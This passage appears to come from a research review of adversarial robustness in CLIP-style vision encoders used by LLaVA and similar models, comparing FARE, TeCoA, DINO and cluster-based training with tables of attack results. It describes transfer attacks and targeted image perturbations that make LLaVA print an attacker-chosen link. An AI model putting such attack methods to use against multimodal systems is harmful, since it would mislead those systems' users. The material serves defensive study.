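FARE's clearest advantage is on clean images. Under attack, it does better on captioning, but the two methods perform about equally on VQAv2. Training with the larger perturbation budget makes both methods more robust but reduces their performance on clean images.

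Schlarmann and colleagues also write that their encoder makes covert attacks on users impossible. They mean targeted attacks, such as an image of a street that makes LLaVA print a web link chosen by the attacker. The encoders trained at 4/255 resisted these, but the untargeted attack at 4/255, meant only to spoil the caption, still cut the FARE model's caption score by 60%.

### Successors and the patch tokens

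Later methods are mostly designed to improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy when CLIP classifies images it was not fine-tuned on. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports robust accuracy 23.84% higher than FARE's and clean accuracy 3.41% lower. Its method uses attention between text and image, which depends on individual patches, so the method probably constrains them more than a loss on the class token alone.

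Training details can matter as much as the loss. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that TeCoA originally used a weak two-step attack with a budget of 1/255, and that Schlarmann and colleagues got better results from the same loss with ten steps and a different optimizer. Comparisons with the original TeCoA therefore exaggerate the advantage of newer methods.

*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts several methods by what they hold fixed. FARE matches the original encoder's features, PMG-AFT matches its predictions, and AdvFLYP does both while training on image-text pairs from the web. The paper's own method limits how far an image's representation may drift, and the limit depends on how the original text encoder responds near that image.

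All of these pursue robust classification, for which CLIP uses the class token. A defence built for LLaVA could apply FARE's idea to each patch token instead:

$$\max_{\lVert z - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_i \lVert t_i(z) - t_i^{\text{Org}}(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $t_i$ is the token of patch $i$ just before the last layer. The inner maximization would then be the token loss of VT-Attack, and changes that cancel in the class token would no longer go unpunished. Like that token loss, it has no term for clusters. It would preserve them only because it holds every token near its original place.

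### Perturbations that transfer between encoders

Mei and colleagues tested both robust encoders with VEAttack, which turns patch tokens away from their clean directions. They computed perturbations separately on CLIP, TeCoA and FARE, then ran each set of perturbed images through three versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one with each encoder. The perturbation budget was 8/255, twice the budget used to train the robust encoders. The table shows CIDEr scores on COCO.

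| Perturbation computed on | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (clean) | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 |

Perturbations made on CLIP destroy the CLIP model's captions but barely affect either robust model. Those made on FARE, however, cut the CLIP model's score by two thirds, and those made on TeCoA cut it by four fifths. The TeCoA model even scores higher on images attacked through CLIP than on clean ones, probably because the attacked scores come from a sample of 500 images and the clean scores from the whole test set. Differences of a few points from the clean row therefore mean little.

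When each model is attacked through its own encoder, the FARE model scores 48.6 and the TeCoA model 25.3, but perturbations computed on TeCoA reduce the FARE model's score to 25.1. VEAttack therefore missed a much more harmful perturbation within the same budget when it attacked FARE directly. OpenFlamingo shows the same pattern, with the FARE model scoring 36.4 when attacked through FARE and 22.6 when attacked through TeCoA. Judged by the worst result in each column, the two robust encoders are about equally robust in LLaVA. A defence has to withstand the best attack available, so 48.6 overstates FARE's protection.

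The robust encoders also make better substitutes for attacking quite different models. At 16/255, perturbations made on CLIP lowered MiniGPT-4's score from 96.7 to 55.2, while those made on FARE lowered it to 8.9. Perturbations made on CLIP lowered Qwen-VL's score from 138.5 to 131.2, and those made on FARE lowered it to 101.4. Publishing a robust encoder may therefore help people who attack models that don't use it.

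### The explanation from large deviations

Mei and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the kind of change an attack must make to fool each encoder. In their account, faint, fine-grained noise can fool CLIP by exploiting its particular weights. FARE is trained to resist such noise, so an attack on it has to change features that carry meaning, which other encoders also rely on.

The evidence is a set of heatmaps showing how far the patch tokens move from their clean values over the 100 steps of the attack. Perturbations computed on CLIP barely move FARE's tokens, but those computed on FARE move CLIP's tokens a long way early in the attack.

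The small movement of FARE's tokens explains why attacks made on CLIP fail on FARE, but the other half of the account is less certain. CLIP's tokens reportedly deviate more under perturbations made on FARE than under perturbations made on CLIP itself. Yet CLIP's caption score is 38.7 under the perturbations made on FARE and only 3.7 under those made on CLIP. The perturbation that moves the tokens further does less damage, so distance can't be what determines the caption. VEAttack optimizes the tokens' directions, and the direction it finds for CLIP may be the most damaging one for CLIP.

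The heatmaps also don't measure meaning or how fine the noise is. Mei and colleagues could test their claim about the noise by filtering the fine detail out of each perturbation and checking which ones still work. If their account is right, the perturbations made on CLIP should stop working after filtering, while those made on FARE should mostly still work.

### Neural collapse under attack

The encoders above resist attacks without any loss term for clusters. If tight, well-separated clusters protected a network by themselves, ordinary image classifiers should be very robust, because long training gives them almost ideal clusters of classes. Researchers call this neural collapse. The features of all training images in a class converge to the class mean, and the means, measured from their common centre, spread out at equal angles. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two of them approaches

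$$-\frac{1}{C-1},$$

the widest spread that $C$ directions can have. For ten classes the cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* that earlier work had suggested this arrangement helps against adversarial attacks. They tested convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Standard attacks can reduce the accuracy of such networks to zero. Under attack, the features no longer gathered at the class means, and the equal angles disappeared.

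In a second test, the attack targeted a chosen wrong class for each image, with equal numbers of images assigned to every class. The attacked images' features then pointed almost exactly in the direction of the target class's mean. Su and colleagues call this leaping between clusters. Grouping the attacked images by feature direction would probably still produce one tight cluster per class, but the images in it would belong to other classes. A network can therefore have nearly perfect clusters before an attack and similar ones after it, yet misclassify every attacked image.

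Adversarially trained networks also collapsed, with clean and perturbed training images clustering around the same class means, though with more scatter than in an ordinary network. TRADES, another robust training method, produced much less collapse while fitting the training data equally well. In both cases, looser clusters accompanied greater robustness, so tight clustering is probably not what makes a network robust.

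In ordinary networks, a classifier that assigned each image to the nearest class mean in an early layer had significant accuracy on attacked images that fooled the full network. This advantage disappeared in later layers. The perturbation's effect evidently grows through the network until it exceeds the distance between clusters.

### Separation relative to movement

That last observation leads to the margin argument. Suppose two cluster centres lie a distance $D$ apart, every clean feature lies within $r$ of its own centre, and no perturbation within the budget moves a feature by more than $m$. An attacked feature is then at most $r + m$ from its own centre and at least $D - (r + m)$ from the other one. A classifier that picks the nearest centre can't fail as long as

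$$r + m < \frac{D}{2}.$$

Separation ($D$) and tightness ($r$) help only relative to $m$. Multiplying every feature by ten moves the clusters ten times further apart but does not help, because $m$ also grows tenfold.

Suppose an ordinary encoder has tight clusters, and a budget of 4/255 can move a feature by 12 units. A robust encoder has looser clusters that lie closer together, but the same budget can move a feature by only 1 unit. Suppose also that the movement is proportional to the budget.

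| Encoder | $D$ | $r$ | $m$ at 4/255 | Safe if $m$ is below | Safe if budget is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 10 | 0.5 | 12 | 4.5 | 1.5/255 |
| Ordinary, perfectly tight | 10 | 0 | 12 | 5 | 1.7/255 |
| Robust | 6 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 6/255 |
| Robust, tightened | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8/255 |

The ordinary encoder would score better on any measure of cluster quality, but it fails at a perturbation of 4/255, and the robust encoder does not. Reducing the cluster radius $r$ by 0.5 adds 2/255 to the robust encoder's safe budget but less than 0.2/255 to the ordinary encoder's. Tightening clusters therefore helps very little unless training has already made the features stable.

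CLIP's comparison with text works the same way. *TIMA* (2024) defines the margin of an attacked image as its cosine with the most confusing wrong class minus its cosine with the right one, so the attack succeeds when the margin rises above zero. Suppose a clean dog photograph has a cosine of 0.28 with "dog" and at most 0.22 with any other class. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if two image vectors lie a distance $d$ apart and one has length $\ell$, their cosines with any text differ by at most $2d/\ell$. An attack can change the difference between two cosines by at most $4d/\ell$, so to close the gap of 0.06 it must move the image vector by at least 0.015 times its length. If FARE training keeps every perturbed vector closer than that to the original, the label can't change.

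FARE therefore acts only on $m$. LLaVA, however, feeds its tokens to a language model, not to a classifier that assigns each one to the nearest centre. The language model might depend on differences between tokens that are much smaller than the distances between clusters, so tokens could stay well inside their clusters and still lead to a wrong caption.

### Training for compact clusters

Two studies added a cluster term to adversarial training, which is the case where the margin argument predicts a modest benefit.

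In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) removed the nonlinear parts of trained networks, which reduced each network to a single matrix with one weight vector per class, and compared these vectors. In adversarially trained networks, the vectors for cats, dogs and other animals pointed in similar directions, as did those for vehicles, while the two groups pointed in opposite directions. This pattern was much weaker in ordinary networks. The class means of features from the original, nonlinear networks showed a similar pattern.

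This clustering differs from neural collapse because it concerns which classes lie near each other, rather than how tightly the images of one class gather. It also brings some classes closer together, which attacks exploit. Attacks often made the robust network mistake one animal for another, but their success in making it mistake vehicles for animals fell almost to zero. This agrees well with the margin argument, since attacks succeeded where the distances between classes were short. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports controlled tests that likewise suggest the geometry of the categories is a more direct cause of adversarial examples than statistical factors.

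Bai and colleagues then added a penalty that pulls a network's outputs for classes in the same group towards their average. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding set of attacks, rose from 46.58% to 47.21% for the best checkpoint and from 41.90% to 43.21% for the last one. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about half a point, so the first gain could easily be chance. Accuracy on clean images also rose by about 1.2 points, which suggests that the penalty made the features somewhat better overall, not specifically more robust.

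Bui, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness*, tested tightness more directly. Their local term pulls the features of an attacked image towards those of the original image, which reduces $m$. Their global term pulls images of one class together and pushes different classes apart, which reduces $r$ and increases $D$. A third set of terms keeps the classifier's boundary out of dense regions. They added the terms one after another on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

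| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 99.5% | 0.84% |
| Adversarial | 99.27% | 88.1% |
| With local term | 99.41% | 91.43% |
| With local and global terms | 99.35% | 94.52% |
| With all terms | 99.36% | 94.96% |

Adversarial training accounts for 87 points of the improvement and the global term for about 3. The global term was added after the local one, so the table doesn't show its effect alone. The table also has no row for compactness without adversarial training, the comparison needed to tell whether tight clusters alone can protect a network.

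The benefit was smaller on harder images. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, all the terms together raised accuracy under attack from 44.08% to 44.72%, or from 37.52% to 40.17% when the underlying method was TRADES. A smaller network gained about four points with either method. Bui and colleagues tried several variants of gradient descent to find the strongest attack, so weak testing is not an obvious explanation for the gains. But the terms added less than a point to a strong baseline, so they are clearly not the main source of robustness.

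### DINO and other self-supervised encoders

DINO's patch tokens separate objects from their background well enough for TokenCut to outline the objects without labels. If grouping patches well made an encoder robust, DINO should have an advantage. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (Rando, Naimi and colleagues, 2022) compared DINO with a vision transformer of the same size trained on labels, and with a convolutional network. The perturbation budgets here are fractions of the full brightness range, so 0.03 is just under 8/255.

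| Network | Clean | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 77.9% | 56.8% | 0.0% |
| Supervised, ViT-B/16 | 80.2% | 47.7% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.7% | 43.9% | 0.1% |

DINO does somewhat better at the tiny budget, which is about a quarter of one brightness step and would be lost when saving the image in the usual format. At 0.03, its accuracy is zero. Against a cruder attack that takes a single step of 0.03, DINO keeps 1.8% accuracy and the supervised transformer 17.3%. Zhou and colleagues linked grouping to robustness against noise and other ordinary corruptions, but that link evidently doesn't extend to computed attacks.

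Rando and colleagues also joined the class tokens of the last four layers into one vector per image and plotted these vectors in two dimensions. Attacked images stayed near clean images of their true class, although the classifier misclassified all of them, but they formed a separate group within each class. This differs from the leaping that Su and colleagues found, perhaps because the attack did not target a particular class, though two-dimensional plots also distort distances.

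The attacked vectors still contained much of the information needed for the right answer. On a simplified task with nine broad classes, Rando and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained a new classifier on both clean and attacked images. It averaged 87.3% accuracy over a range of attacks, though accuracy on clean images fell by four points. The attacks had targeted the old classifier, so an attacker who knew about the new one would do better. Even so, the original failure can't have happened because the vectors lost all usable content. The old classifier had learned to classify clean vectors, much as LLaVA's language model has learned to use clean tokens.

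*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compares seven self-supervised methods with one supervised network. Averaged over many attacks, most of the self-supervised networks lost less accuracy on ImageNet than the supervised one. This advantage nearly disappeared for segmentation. On the Pascal VOC photographs, attacks reduced DINO's overlap with the true regions from 77.0% to 18.9%, and the supervised network's from 74.2% to 16.5%.

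Çağatan and colleagues infer that the attacks mainly break the segmentation module rather than the encoder, because they harmed all the networks to a similar degree. They didn't test this by attacking the encoder alone. The encoders were also convolutional networks, so the result is weak evidence about patch tokens. In the ImageNet test, where DINO was available in both designs, the larger vision transformer lost 42% of its accuracy and the convolutional version lost 55%.

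They also measured the distances within and between classes on CIFAR-10 and found no meaningful relation to robustness. With only eight networks, they could have missed a moderate relation. But the margin argument gives a reason to expect this result, because they measured distances only in the clean clusters and not how far an attack moves the features.

### Measuring the tokens of a robust encoder

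None of these measurements shows how tokens cluster in a robust encoder. The class-cluster studies treat each image as one point. Mei and colleagues' heatmaps follow patch tokens, but show only how far the tokens move, not whether they stay together. The heatmaps also omit the case that matters most for a defence, in which the attack uses FARE and FARE then processes the attacked image.

The necessary data would be easy to collect, since Schlarmann and colleagues have released their encoders. A researcher could run k-means on the clean tokens of CLIP, TeCoA and FARE for the same photographs, and compare the silhouette scores to find out whether robust training tightens the clusters. They could then attack each encoder and measure how far the cluster means shift and how much the tokens scatter around them, to see whether the training limits either change. The test should include perturbations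 made on TeCoA, because they harm the FARE model more than perturbations made on FARE itself do.

A more informative comparison would raise the attack budget on FARE until its clusters scatter as much, relative to their clean spread, as CLIP's do at 2/255. If scattered clusters cause the failures, LLaVA's captions should then be about equally bad with both encoders. If LLaVA still described the dog correctly with FARE, the tokens would have kept their content even though their clusters had scattered.
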